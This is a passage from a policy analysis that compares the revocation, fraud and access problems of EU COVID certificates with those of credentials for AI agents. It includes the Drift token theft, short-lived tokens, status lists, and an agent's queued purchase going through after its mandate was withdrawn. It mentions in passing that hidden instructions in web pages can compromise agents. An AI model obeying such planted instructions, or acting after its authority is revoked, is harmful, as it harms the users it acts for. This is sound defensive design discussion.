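A signature that matched in November still matches in December, whatever has happened in between. A credential can become wrong in three ways, and each needs its own remedy:

| What went wrong | Health certificate | Agent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts changed | Protection faded after the dose | The operator replaced the model | An end date or a fresh check |
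| The statement was false from the start | The clinic never gave the dose | The laboratory mixed up two releases | Cancel that credential |
| The issuer's key is no longer safe | A thief copied a country's private key | A thief copied the laboratory's private key | Stop accepting the key and reissue what it signed |

### The 270-day limit

When the EU designed its certificate, it set no acceptance period for vaccination because there was too little data on how long protection would last. By late 2021 governments were setting their own limits, and travellers had to look up each country's rule. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2288* (2021) replaced these national limits with a single one for travel. From 1 February 2022, countries could accept proof of a primary course (the initial one or two doses) for exactly 270 days after the last dose. Ana Silva had her second dose in Lisbon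 on 5 July 2021, so her certificate was good until 1 April 2022.

European health authorities recommended boosters from six months after the primary course, and the Commission added three months so that countries had time to offer them. It did not derive the resulting 270-day limit from a measurement of how infectious vaccinated people were. Two doses gave little protection against symptomatic Omicron infections after six months, so Ana's certificate was still valid after most of her protection had gone. Booster certificates had no limit because nobody yet had the data to set one.

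The Commission put the time limit in the checking apps instead of the certificates. The apps compared the date of the dose with the date of the check, so nobody needed a new certificate and the limit could change with the evidence. Countries had six weeks to update their apps.

An airline could treat test results the same way. It might accept results up to 60 days old, then cut the limit to a week when someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in web pages. The laboratory would only have to state the test date, not predict how long the result would stay useful. But each airline would have to hear about the new attack and act on it, and developers could not be sure how long a test they had paid for would count.

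### Cancelling certificates across borders

An expiry date does little about a certificate that was false from the start. Several member states could already cancel such certificates at home, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU Digital COVID Certificate*, but one that Portugal had cancelled could still pass a check in Vienna. The Commission adopted rules to fix this across the EU on 21 March 2022, almost nine months after the launch. The rules applied from late April, and by August every member state had lifted its travel restrictions, so they came too late for most of the journeys they were meant to protect.

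Under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/483* (2022), the issuing country computes a hash of the cancelled certificate's signature and keeps the first 16 bytes as a fingerprint. It uploads signed batches of up to 1,000 fingerprints to the gateway, which makes them available to other countries unchanged. The lists contain no names or reasons for cancellation, and no country can cancel another's certificates. Each country decided how to send the lists from its own system to the phones used to check certificates. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)753* (2022) calls that part of the mechanism non-binding.

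Countries could also revoke certificates because of a clerical error or a defective batch of vaccine, so some holders had done nothing wrong. Issuers had to inform these holders where possible, but often could not trace people with paper certificates, and the Commission did not want issuers to collect contact details just for this purpose. Some people would therefore have found out only when their certificate was rejected at a check. The mechanism also excluded temporary suspensions, so if a country suspended a vaccinated person's certificate after a positive test, other countries would go on accepting it.

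### A misused system or a leaked key

In October 2021, EU vaccine certificates with valid signatures appeared in the name of Adolf Hitler. In *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it* (Educated Guesswork), Eric Rescorla writes that how the EU could recover depends on whether someone had misused a signing system or copied the private key.

If someone misused the system, the authorities can take it offline, fix the weakness and keep using the same signing key. If they kept a copy of every certificate it signed, they can compare these with the vaccination records and cancel the false ones. If they know only when the misuse happened, they can have apps reject every certificate issued in that period, including those of some honest holders.

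A thief with the key can sign certificates on his own computer, in any number and with any date. Nobody can list them all, so the country has to withdraw the key, and every certificate signed with it fails. A phone app can fetch a replacement automatically, but anyone using a printout has to get a new one.

Rescorla asked whether a country could avoid reissuing everything by publishing a list of the genuine certificates. He used Poland, which has nearly 40 million people, and a 16-byte fingerprint for each certificate:

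40,000,000 × 16 bytes = 640,000,000 bytes, or 640 megabytes

Every checking device would have to download this list, whereas all the public keys in the scheme took up less than one megabyte. Rescorla thought each fingerprint needed at least 10 bytes to be safe, and a list of 10-byte fingerprints would still take up 400 megabytes. At the EU average of five certificates per person, the list of 16-byte fingerprints would grow to 3.2 gigabytes.

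The app can download much less if it asks a server about each certificate, but then the server's operator may find out something about the holder:

| Method | Download | What the operator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 640 MB, plus updates | Nothing about the holder |
| Direct question | A few bytes per check | Which certificate someone showed, when and roughly where |
| Question through a relay | A few bytes per check | Which certificate and when, but not where if the relay is honest |
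| First 10 bits of the fingerprint | About 625 KB per check | That the holder is one of about 39,000 people |
| Private lookup | Depends on the design | That a check took place |

With partial fingerprints, the app sends the first few bits of a certificate's fingerprint and receives every fingerprint that starts with them. Ten bits divide 40 million certificates into 1,024 groups. Fifteen bits would cut the download to about 20 kilobytes but narrow the holder down to one of about 1,200 people. A busy restaurant would soon download most of the list anyway.

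Private lookup lets an app check a list without revealing which entry it is looking up. In one simple version, two servers run by separate organisations hold the same list. The app has one server combine a random selection of entries, and the other combine the same selection with the wanted entry added or removed. The difference between the two answers is the wanted entry, but each server receives only a random-looking selection. Rescorla suggested adapting Checklist, a private lookup system designed for services that warn people about dangerous websites.

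He also thought that a country might reasonably ignore a few false certificates, since vaccines didn't give perfect protection. Airlines can less easily ignore false credentials for agents, because a program with one could file thousands of refund claims overnight, while a diner with a false certificate can eat in only one restaurant at a time.

### Tokens that last minutes

Agents are always online, so an issuer can give them very short-lived credentials. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. The agent then asks for a new token, and the issuer refuses if someone has revoked the agent's authority. Renewing tokens this often adds delay and work. A million constantly active agents would need about 3,300 new tokens a second.

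The benefit is clearest after a theft:

| Situation | Five-minute token | Year-long credential |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use if nobody notices | 5 minutes | 365 days |
| Average use if stolen at a random moment | 2.5 minutes | About 6 months |
| Owner revokes it 12 days after the theft | At most 5 minutes | 12 days |
| Same, but verifiers update their lists daily | At most 5 minutes | Up to 13 days |

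The 12 days come from a real case in August 2025, when a thief used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent made by the company Salesloft, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, traced the thefts back to 8 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The campaign affected up to 700 companies, according to CPO Magazine. Revocation works only if someone knows which credentials to cancel, and Google's investigators did not confirm until 28 August that the thief had also used Drift's email tokens on 9 August.

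A short lifetime limits the use of a stolen token only if the thief can't renew it. OAuth often pairs a short-lived access token with a longer-lived refresh token that can obtain new access tokens, and Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds. An issuer should therefore require the agent to prove at each renewal that it holds its private key.

Even if a token expires after five minutes, a thief making ten requests a second could make 3,000 requests in that time. South suggests limiting the number of operations, so a token might allow only one purchase however fast its holder works.

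### Status lists

A laboratory's test result or a mandate that runs until Friday has to last longer than five minutes. Verifiers can check such credentials against a status list. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a format that the IETF has approved and is preparing to publish. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long row of bits, sets the bit to 1 if it revokes the credential, and signs the row. The airline downloads the whole row and looks up the position it needs.

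The row compresses well because most of the bits are the same. For 100 million credentials with 1% revoked, it takes 1.3 megabytes, while a list of 16-byte identifiers for the revoked ones takes 15.3 megabytes. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024) uses the same idea and requires at least 131,072 entries, so that the issuer can't tell which entry a verifier is looking up.

An issuer could get around this by making a separate list for each credential, like the "spiked" certificates that van Gulik warned about. Websites can also use a credential's position in the list to link an agent's visits, or keep checking that position long after the agent has left. To prevent this, Looker and colleagues recommend giving the holder a batch of credentials, each to be used only once.

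Verifiers usually keep a downloaded list for a while. If the airline updates its copy on the hour, a revocation at 10:05 has no effect there until 11:00. A status list also can't stop forgeries made with a leaked key, because the forger can give a fake credential the same list position as a valid one.

### A model updated overnight

At 2 a.m. the assistant's operator replaces release 4.1 with 4.2. The laboratory's credential is still true of release 4.1, so the laboratory has no reason to revoke it. If the assistant runs on attested hardware, the next attestation report will contain a measurement that doesn't match the credential. But if the airline accepts each attestation result for an hour, it could rely on the test of release 4.1 until 3 a.m.

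After that, the airline should treat the agent as untested, even if the update repaired a fault. The operator can avoid this gap by sending release 4.2 to the laboratory before users get it. Otherwise, the airline might let the agent search for fares but not claim refunds until the new result arrives. If the operator later goes back to release 4.1, the old credential will match again. The laboratory therefore needs to revoke a faulty release's credential even if nobody seems to be using that release.

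With a hosted model that nobody attests, the airline would learn of the change only if the operator reported it.

### A mandate withdrawn in mid-purchase

The traveller withdraws her $400 mandate on Tuesday afternoon. Her assistant confirms the cancellation and shuts down, and the issuer revokes the assistant's token. But the assistant has already passed the job to a sub-agent, which has reserved a seat and queued the purchase. The queue can still turn the reservation into a ticket, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In their software tests, cancellation alone let such late actions through, but a block at the point where the action takes effect stopped them, even after a restart.

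For a purchase, her wallet is a good place for that block because it controls the release of the payment token. If the wallet has already released the token, the airline may have sold the ticket, in which case she will need a refund. Hopley (2026), in *Categorical Mandate Cancellation Receipt Format for Agentic-Payment Flows*, proposes a record of who cancelled a standing authorisation, why, and when the cancellation took effect, which could help settle whether she cancelled before the sale.

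A cancellation also has to reach every system that enforces it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent revocations to two receivers, each of which served four gateways that control an agent's access to tools. They then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but in every round 112 of the agent's 225 calls still went through, because the cut-off gateways handled exactly 112 calls. The experiment didn't measure how often links break. A wallet shouldn't display "cancelled" until the systems that enforce the cancellation have confirmed it.

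Sub-agents make this harder, and South calls revocation along a chain of delegated tokens "largely unsolved". *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one remedy, in which each sub-agent's credential depends on regular signals from the agent above it and lapses soon after the signals stop. But the travel sub-agent may also be booking for someone else, so *VERA* (2026) would revoke only the withdrawn delegation and leave the sub-agent's other authority in place.

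### A flaw behind millions of agents

If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of agents use, revoking all the agents' credentials protects the airlines but cuts off every user at once. Estonia faced a similar choice with its identity cards in 2017. On 30 August, researchers told the government about a flaw in the chips of around 800,000 cards (Information System Authority, *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*, 2017). An attacker who could afford enough computing power could in theory calculate a card's private key from its public key.

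Estonia left the cards working for nine weeks while engineers prepared an update, then suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November. People could update their cards from home or at a police service point. Despite technical problems in the first days, they had renewed 494,000 cards by the end of March, or 95% of those in electronic use. The Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) adds that the government revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others and knew of no abuse. The cards remained valid as physical identity documents throughout, and people could use a separate mobile ID for online services. A review quoted in Schneier on Security's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) recommended more such alternatives and a greater capacity to update and replace cards.

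An operator such as Meta could repair its agents faster, because it can change the software for everyone without asking users to do anything. It might also have much less time, because attacking an Estonian card took costly computing, while anyone can copy a hidden instruction onto a web page for free.

Publishing a mass revocation is easy. A status list with all 100 million entries revoked compresses to about 12 kilobytes, because every bit is the same. But the revocation disrupts users in the middle of a trip, and shops lose orders, so some shops may put off acting on it. An issuer could suspend the credentials instead of revoking them, and an airline could block only what the flaw makes dangerous. For example, it might let agents look up flight times but ask travellers to approve payments themselves. An operator could also keep a second model ready, as Estonia had mobile ID to fall back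 on, but a laboratory would need to test the agent with that model before the emergency.

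## Fraud: genuine signatures on false statements

An issuer can revoke a false credential only after someone notices it, and the hardest ones to notice carry a genuine signature. The European Commission reported in March 2022 that the EU's system could detect a forged certificate immediately, but not one that a real issuer had signed based on a lie.

A fraudster needs only one part of the system to fail:

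| What fails | With health certificates | With agents | Does checking the signature help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document is counterfeit | A phone app imitates the official one | A program gives a well-known agent's name as its own | Yes |
| An authorised issuer lies or is careless | A nurse records a dose she never gave | A laboratory passes an agent it hardly tested | No |
| Someone misuses an issuer's account | A thief logs in as a doctor | A thief logs in to an operator's signing service | No |
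| Someone copies an issuer's key | A thief signs certificates on his own computer | A thief signs test results in the laboratory's name | Only once verifiers drop the key |
| Someone else uses a genuine credential | A diner shows a friend's certificate | A ticket tout rents a stranger's credential | Only if the verifier can also identify the holder |

### A vaccination certificate for Adolf Hitler

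On Tuesday 26 October 2021, several people reported a QR code online that certified the vaccination of Adolf Hitler, born on 1 January 1900. The next day the Italian news agency ANSA reported that sellers on the dark web were offering passes signed with a stolen key, and that the EU had called high-level meetings. On Thursday the security news site Threatpost (2021) scanned a Hitler certificate with Italy's official app, which accepted it, as did Germany's app. A certificate for Mickey Mouse still worked, but one for SpongeBob SquarePants no longer did.

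A person could obtain a real signature without having the key, because clinics got their signatures from a national service. Anyone who could log in as a nurse could have requested a certificate in a false name, such as Mickey Mouse. Many people suspected a stolen key, however, because the signatures were valid. The Irish Times' *Covid pass for double-jabbed ‘Adolf Hitler’ subject of Dutch inquiry* noted that a working code must have come from real keys, and that someone on a hacker forum was offering codes in any name for €300.

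On the Thursday, the Commission told Threatpost that the certificates had apparently come from "persons with valid credentials to access the national IT systems", or from someone misusing such credentials. As far as it knew, nobody had compromised the signing keys. France and Poland were investigating, and the member states had agreed to block two certificates.

*Oppdrag 548* (2021), a report from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet) to its ministry, describes the episode. The problem was smaller than early warnings had suggested, and investigators had identified six false certificates by 28 October. Italy had meanwhile blocked some genuine French and Polish certificates because they were signed with the same keys as the false ones. It agreed to accept them again after France and Poland explained their findings. Norway's risk assessment already covered insiders selling access and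 criminals breaking into the system, so the directorate saw no reason to change it.

The Norwegian authorities still did not know in early November how the fraudsters had gained access. The Connexion's *France and Poland open probe into Hitler and Spongebob health passes* reported another theory, that the certificates came from unprotected web portals in North Macedonia. The official accounts differ slightly. The eHealth Network's (2022) minutes of a meeting on 8 November list "a leak of private keys" among recent incidents, "but no security breach as such". The Commission's report of March 2022 found no reason to believe that anyone had compromised a key. After checking with member states, the Commission attributed the known fraud cases mostly to individual staff at authorised issuers.

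Misused access is a more likely explanation than a stolen key. A thief with a country's key could have made any number of certificates, but investigators had found only six. That isn't conclusive, because a thief could have kept most of the certificates hidden.

### What dark-web sellers offered

The Hitler certificate appeared while researchers at Aalborg University were studying the trade. *COVID-19 Vaccination Certificates in the Darkweb* (Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues, 2021) describes a market of 17 marketplaces and 10 shops run by single vendors. An earlier study, with data up to April, had found five platforms. Asking prices ran from $39 to almost $2,800, the highest for a paper and a digital certificate registered in the United Kingdom.

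The researchers could not verify most of the listings, and many sellers had no reviews or sales history. They could, however, scan the sample codes that some sellers displayed, using the official French and Danish apps. Three sellers show how much a valid sample proves:

| Asking price | Sample | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| $405 | Valid, but it belonged to a real person who had shown it publicly for work | The seller, whose account was ten days old, had probably just copied it |
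| $450 | Valid and signed by France's health insurer, in the name of someone the researchers could not identify | The seller may have had access to an issuing system |
| €250 | Several valid codes, including one for an invented person | The seller, or a supplier, could obtain real signatures |

The shop that charged €250 advertised certificates from 25 EU countries. In its promotional video, a dashboard showed more than 1,700 sales and over $450,000 in earnings, or about $265 per sale. That is close to the advertised price, but the sellers could have invented both numbers.

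Most sellers said they had accomplices in hospitals or health organisations, or had hacked into the issuing systems. Either method fits the Commission's account better than a stolen key does, but the claims were also part of a sales pitch. Some sellers offered other people's codes, which would fail if the waiter asked for an identity card.

### Fakes that only had to look right

In Australia, many fakes had no valid signature. Childs (2022), in *The distribution of fake Australian vaccine digital certificates on an alt-tech platform*, studied 2,589 posts and comments on Gab, a social network with little moderation. Between October 2021 and March 2022, five distributors used Gab to share apps that imitated the official ones. They accepted donations but charged nothing, because they opposed vaccine mandates and government surveillance. Penalties that remove a seller's profit would do little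 to deter such distributors.

The apps worked where staff looked at the screen and did not check the record behind it. Users told each other to avoid international travel and other situations that might involve a government database. One user wrote that a man checking passes at a café had recognised the fake and let him in anyway. Childs could not count the apps' users. The most popular distributor had about 7,000 followers, but some may only have read the posts.

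The standard American paper card had nothing a doorman could scan. By August 2021, customs officers in Memphis had intercepted 3,017 counterfeit cards in 121 seizures that year, according to The Washington Times (2021). Some had spelling mistakes. *COVID-19 Health Passes* (Ortiz-Millán, 2023) describes a New Jersey woman who sold several hundred fake cards at $200 each, including to hospital and nursing home staff.

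A real clinic could issue false vaccination cards more effectively than a forger. US prosecutors charged the owner of a midwifery practice in Albany, New York, and a colleague with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, the indictment alleges that they enrolled the practice as a vaccination site and gave cards to unvaccinated people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2023 Case Summaries* (2023) put the number of forged cards at nearly 2,700, almost as many as the Memphis officers had seized.

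According to Good Morning America, prosecutors alleged that the practice also made more than 2,600 false entries in the state's vaccination database between June 2021 and March 2022, and that its recorded vaccinations outpaced those at large state-run sites. A false entry can be more useful than a fake card because New York's digital pass drew on the state's registries, so the entry could also have produced a digital certificate with a valid signature.

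### France's rising count

France published unusually detailed figures on false passes, and they rose quickly:

| When | Number | Who counted, and what |
|---|---:|---|
| September 2021 | 36,000 | Health insurer: people suspected of having a false pass |
| Mid-December 2021 | 110,000 | Interior ministry: false passes in circulation |
| 20 December 2021 | 182,000 | Interior ministry: false passes since the scheme began |
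| 30 December 2021 | 192,483 | Police and gendarmerie: false passes recorded |
| Early 2022 | 300,000 | Health insurer: false passes it was preparing to cancel |

France's health insurer suspected about 270 health workers of fraud in its first count, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Faux pass sanitaires 270 soignants suspectés de fraude par l'Assurance maladie*. The same publication's *Covid 110 000 faux passes sanitaires circulent en France* quotes the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, complaining that the fraud was very hard to prove because real doctors and nurses were often complicit.

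Other health workers were victims. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *182 000 faux passes sanitaires générés depuis leur instauration* reported that one network used pharmacists' identities to create between 5,000 and 10,000 passes and made about €2 million. That is €200 to €400 a pass, similar to prices on the dark web.

The count of fake passes reached 300,000 after the insurer searched its files for implausible totals. It found prescribers who were listed as having vaccinated tens of thousands of people but said they had vaccinated none. Criminals had been using their professional identities, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *L'assurance maladie va annuler 300 000 faux passes vaccinaux*. Many of these passes had probably existed for months, so the rise from 36,000 to 300,000 partly reflects better searching.

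False passes could stay in use after they were found. In Assemblée nationale's *Lutte contre la fraude aux passes sanitaires*, a record of parliamentary questions from January 2022, Paul-André Colombani pointed out that only 3,600 of the 182,000 false passes found, or about 2%, were on the blacklist. He also thought the total was too low because it included only proven fraud. Darmanin replied that the authorities had opened 435 investigations and fined 1,919 people for lending their passes. Probably few lenders were caught, since checkers can detect a borrowed pass only by comparing it with an identity card.

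### Why nobody knows the true rate

In March 2022 the Commission called the overall number of fraudulent or mistaken certificates "very low", against more than 1.7 billion issued (GTP Headlines' *New EU Mechanism Detects Fake Covid Certificates* (2022)). The French figures are consistent with this, since even 300,000 false passes would be less than 0.02% of the EU total.

But the total number of certificates is a poor measure to compare fraud against, because it included more than 500 million test certificates and many people had several certificates. A restaurant wanted to know what share of unvaccinated people could get in with a fake. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 5 million of them unvaccinated, and 300,000 of the unvaccinated have false certificates. Those 300,000 are 0.6% of all adults but 6% of the people the check was meant to stop.

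France's health minister told parliament in January 2022 that 5% of hospitalised Covid patients had false passes, according to The Connexion's *False passes Covid cases hospitalisations Latest figures for France* (2022). Unvaccinated people were more likely to need hospital treatment, so the share among patients would have been higher than in the population. Ortiz-Millán argues that few people would risk using a fake because some countries impose heavy fines and prison sentences. That may be true of most people, but in France the minority who took the risk still numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

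A false entry looks exactly like a true one. The French insurer could spot a doctor with tens of thousands of supposed patients, but a doctor who added two false entries a week to an otherwise accurate list would not stand out. To estimate the true rate of fraud, researchers would have to pick certificate holders at random and find out whether each had been vaccinated. A blood test would not always answer this, because infection also produces antibodies.

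### The same frauds with agents

An imitation like the Australian apps would not get an agent past an airline's software, which checks signatures rather than how a screen looks. It would still work on a website that identifies agents only by the name they give. Where services do check signatures, fraudsters have more reason to target issuers and holders.

A testing laboratory could be careless, or take a bribe to certify an agent it had not tested. A second laboratory with a copy of the same release can catch this by running the tests again, whereas nobody can go back and check whether a nurse gave an injection. But the second laboratory can't repeat the tests if the agent uses a hosted model that the operator has since replaced.

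A stolen login could do more damage with agents than with health certificates. Someone posing as a French doctor could register tens of thousands of patients. A thief who broke into a large operator's signing service could create as many agent credentials within minutes and use them immediately.

Some of these failures have already happened in simpler forms. The thief who stole tokens from the Drift chat agent used genuine credentials. Some unofficial resellers seem to have served different models from the ones they advertised, and in 2026 agents logged in to US banks with customers' passwords. No independent issuer signed a false certificate for an agent in any of these cases, so they don't show how common that kind of fraud is or will become.

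### Renting a credential

An identity check could expose an unvaccinated diner who used a friend's certificate. An agent has no identity card to check. It passes the airline's test by signing a random number with its private key, and the key's owner can sign for someone else. Keeping the key in hardware doesn't prevent this, because the key never has to leave the owner's device.

Personhood credentials are an obvious target for fraud. Suppose a ticket office allows four seats per person and a tout wants 1,000. He needs credentials from 250 people. If he rents each one for $20, he pays $5,000, or $5 a seat. The ticket office correctly verifies that the credentials belong to 250 different real people, but those people have no interest in the concert.

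A company that a card network has approved could also, for a fee, let other companies' agents send requests under its key. The shop would see only the approved company and would not know whose software was buying. Heavy traffic would not necessarily reveal the arrangement, because a company such as Meta may legitimately sign for millions of agents. A mandate from the customer would still show who had authorised a purchase, but not who had built or tested the agent.

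### Public logs of what issuers sign

One defence is a public log in which issuers must record every credential they sign. Sigstore keeps such a log for software, and web browsers require one for the certificates that identify websites. The airline would reject any test result missing from the log.

The airline can check this without downloading the log. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, which it signs and publishes. To show that an entry is in the log, the agent supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the airline recalculates the final hash and compares it with the published one. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, and each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is about 960 bytes.

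A thief who copied the laboratory's key or misused its account would have to enter his forgeries in the log, where the laboratory could find results it had never signed. A corrupt laboratory's false results would look like all the others in the log, but outsiders could at least count how many results it published. They would become suspicious if a laboratory with two employees published 40 full assessments a day.

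Someone still has to count the entries to notice fraud. The Albany practice's alleged entries were in a state database for months while the practice appeared to outpace the state's own sites. A public log improves the odds that someone will notice, because competitors, journalists and airlines can check it too.

Logs suit test results better than mandates, because a test result concerns a software release that thousands of people use, while a mandate contains one traveller's plans. Publishing only a hash of the mandate would hide those plans but still reveal that somebody had signed a mandate at that moment. For health certificates, governments could have published the number of doses each clinic reported without naming any patients.

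### Keys in hardware

An issuer can make its private key much harder to copy by keeping it in a device that signs statements but does not release the key. Such a device would not have prevented the October 2021 forgeries if the Commission was right about their cause, because the signing service would still have signed whatever an authorised user submitted.

Storing the key in hardware does make such a fraud easier to recover from, because an issuer that is confident nobody copied the key doesn't need to withdraw it. Italy briefly blocked French and Polish certificates when it lacked that confidence.

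An issuer can also require two employees to approve each signature, so that one stolen login or one bribe is not enough to get a false statement signed. This would be easy for a laboratory that certifies a few releases a week, but unworkable at a vaccination centre with a long queue.

### Making issuers pay

In France, forgers faced up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. People who used a false pass risked three years and €45,000, but could escape punishment if they agreed to be vaccinated within 30 days. This exemption gave them a reason to come forward and helped the authorities correct the records.

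The penalty for an issuer has to reflect the chance of being caught. If a laboratory can earn $20,000 from a false result and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $400,000 (20,000 ÷ 0.05) before cheating loses money on average. A small laboratory may not have $400,000, so the body that keeps the trust list could require each issuer to hold insurance or put down a deposit.

The rules also need to define the laboratory's liability. If it had to pay for every mistake by an agent it had certified, it would in effect be an insurer and would charge accordingly. A narrower rule would make it pay only if it had reported tests it did not run or had hidden failures. Courts could establish this by examining its records and having someone repeat the tests. Penalties on laboratories would still not stop a thief from signing in an honest laboratory's name.

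### Limits on each account and credential

Caps limit fraud even when nobody has detected it. If each French prescriber's account had been limited to 50 vaccinations a day, a criminal would have needed 600 days to register 30,000 people through one account. To go faster, he would have had to steal more accounts. Large vaccination centres would have needed higher limits, perhaps tied to the number of doses they received.

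For agents, the ticket office's limit of four seats per person already means that the tout has to find 250 people to get 1,000 seats. A limit of two would make him find 500. At $20 a person, his cost would double from $5 to $10 a seat, but a family of four would then need two credentials. The ticket office has to apply the limit to each person rather than each operator, because otherwise all Muse users together could buy only four seats.

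The tout can spread his costs by reusing the same credentials for the next concert. If one ticket office catches him, it can block the 250 pseudonyms it has seen. It can't warn other ticket offices about them, because each site sees different pseudonyms.

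## Uneven access: who cannot get a credential

Measures against fraud also make credentials harder for honest people to get. If a laboratory has to put down a deposit before a trust list admits it, for example, it will charge more for its tests, and some small developers won't be able to pay. An honest person or agent can fail a check because any of four things is missing:

| What is missing | Health certificate | Agent |
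|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | No vaccine has reached the traveller's country | The agent runs on a home computer, and no known company answers for it |
| The proof | The clinic gave the dose, but the authority won't issue a certificate | The agent would pass the test, but its developer can't afford one |
| Recognition | The destination doesn't accept that vaccine | The airline's trust list leaves out the user's bank |
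| A way to present it | The certificate needs a phone, and the traveller has none | The user can't operate the screen on which she has to approve a mandate |

Solving one of these problems often does nothing for the others. For instance, a free certificate doesn't help someone who can't get the vaccine.

### Too few vaccines, and the WHO's objection

In early April 2021, while the EU was still debating its certificate, the World Health Organization (WHO) said that it did not support mandatory proof of vaccination for international travel, on grounds of fairness between countries. *A new definition for global bioethics* (Macklin, 2022) cites an analysis which found that high-income countries had reserved more than half of the world's COVID-19 vaccine doses for 14% of its population. That is at least six times as many doses per person as everyone else had.

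About 190 countries had joined COVAX, a vaccine-sharing scheme that aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. But in January 2021 the WHO's director-general complained that governments were bypassing it. He counted 44 direct deals between countries and manufacturers in 2020 and at least 12 more since the start of the year.

Macklin notes that the yellow card for yellow fever had caused little or no controversy of this kind. But in the spring of 2021, COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in some countries and unavailable in others, and she considers it unjust to demand proof of something people cannot get.

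The European Commission defended its certificate by pointing out that the EU's rules did not oblige any country to demand proof. Governments had already restricted travel, and the certificate gave people a way around those restrictions. On this view, someone without a certificate was no worse off than before. The argument is reasonable for a border that would otherwise be closed, but weaker for a restaurant that used to admit everyone.

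For agents too, the effect of a credential depends on what access they had before. JPMorgan already turns away agents that log in with a customer's password, so if it began admitting those with a credential, the rest would lose nothing. But if a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms began to require a credential, agents without one would lose access they now have.

### People with the dose but not the certificate

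Some people vaccinated in the EU could not get a certificate because they had no national registration or social security number. This mostly affected people outside the country's health system, such as recent arrivals. The EU's rules did not require registration in that system, so the obstacle came from the countries' own procedures.

Others got a certificate with the wrong number of doses. Suppose Ana Silva received her first dose in Lisbon and her second in Vienna. Austria should have issued a certificate for dose 2 of 2 once she showed proof of the first. People in her position told the Commission that their new certificates left out their doses from abroad. A waiter's app could then have treated Ana as only partly vaccinated.

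The Commission traced some of these problems to the scheme's decentralised design. Austria could not look up what Portugal had recorded, so Ana had to carry the proof from one country to the other. The Commission surveyed member states about the problems at the end of 2021 and reported in March 2022 that it had resolved many of them. It gave no figure for the number of people affected.

### Vaccines that counted in one country and not the next

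A certificate could also be correct and validly signed but still not get its holder into a country. Under the EU's Regulation, a country that lifted travel restrictions for vaccinated people had to accept every vaccine authorised for the EU market, but accepting others on the WHO's emergency list was optional. A traveller who had received Covishield, the Indian-made version of the AstraZeneca vaccine, could therefore be let into one member state but not its neighbour.

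China said it would admit foreigners under its vaccine passport only if they had received a Chinese vaccine. Macklin found no clear ethical justification for this rule. It was hard on travellers because few people could choose their vaccine and nobody could undo a vaccination.

In February 2022, nearly eight months after the EU certificate's launch, the Council of the EU recommended that member states lift their restrictions on non-essential travel from outside the EU for people who had received any vaccine approved by the EU or the WHO. By then, 35 countries and territories outside the EU had connected their certificates to the EU system. This let an Austrian app check a foreign certificate's signature, but it did not mean Austria would accept the vaccine named in the certificate.

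### What helped

Free paper certificates meant that nobody needed a smartphone, although the holder still needed an identity document to show with the printout.

Unvaccinated people could qualify with a negative test or a past infection, and every member state had to issue all three kinds of certificate. About three in ten certificates issued by March 2022 were for tests. Many of these probably went to vaccinated people, so the figure doesn't show how many unvaccinated people got in with a test.

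Relying on tests was impractical for daily life. A laboratory test typically counted for 72 hours, so someone would have needed about 120 tests a year (365 ÷ 3) to be admitted at any time. People often had to pay for them. Countries could also refuse a whole category of certificate, and some did not accept certificates of recovery.

From January 2022, EU governments agreed that a country could require travellers without a certificate to take a test before the journey or within 24 hours of arriving, instead of turning them away. They also agreed that children under 12, cross-border commuters and people with essential work should not need a certificate to travel.

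### Which agents and users would be left out

A programmer might run OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on her own computer with an open model. In a sense she is the agent's operator, but she isn't a company and no airline knows who she is. She could sign the agent's requests with her own key, but that would only show that they came from the same unknown person. Secure hardware would let her prove which software she runs, but renting it costs far more than renting an ordinary cloud machine.

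The small travel agency that fine-tuned a model to answer in Welsh has a different problem, which is paying for the test. It is a registered company, and its agent may well be good. But if an assessment costs $20,000 and has to be repeated every quarter, the agency would pay $80,000 a year, or $160 for each of its 500 customers. A company with 3 million users would pay less than 3 cents per user. The agency needs as many test runs as the larger company to show the same failure rate, even though it has fewer customers.

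A traveller in Nairobi might have a mandate signed by her phone and a credential from her bank. If the airline's trust list contains only American and European banks, its software will find a valid signature from an issuer that isn't on the list. Only the airline or whoever keeps its list can add her bank. She could instead use an assistant from a large company that signs for its users, as the Agent Payments Protocol allows, if such a company offers its assistant in Kenya.

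For some people, an agent is the only practical way to use a website. A man who can't use his hands might ask his agent to fill in an airline's forms. If the airline refuses the agent, it in effect refuses him. Credentials can create another obstacle, because he has to approve his mandates on a trusted surface, which might require a fingerprint or a tap on a small button. Exempting disabled users from the checks would force him to give every seller medical information to prove his disability.

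### Amazon v. Perplexity

All of this assumes that services want to let in honest agents. Some would prefer to decide for themselves which agents their customers may use, and a US lawsuit has tested how far they can do so.

Perplexity is an AI company whose web browser, Comet, contains an agent called the Assistant. The browser runs on the user's computer. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

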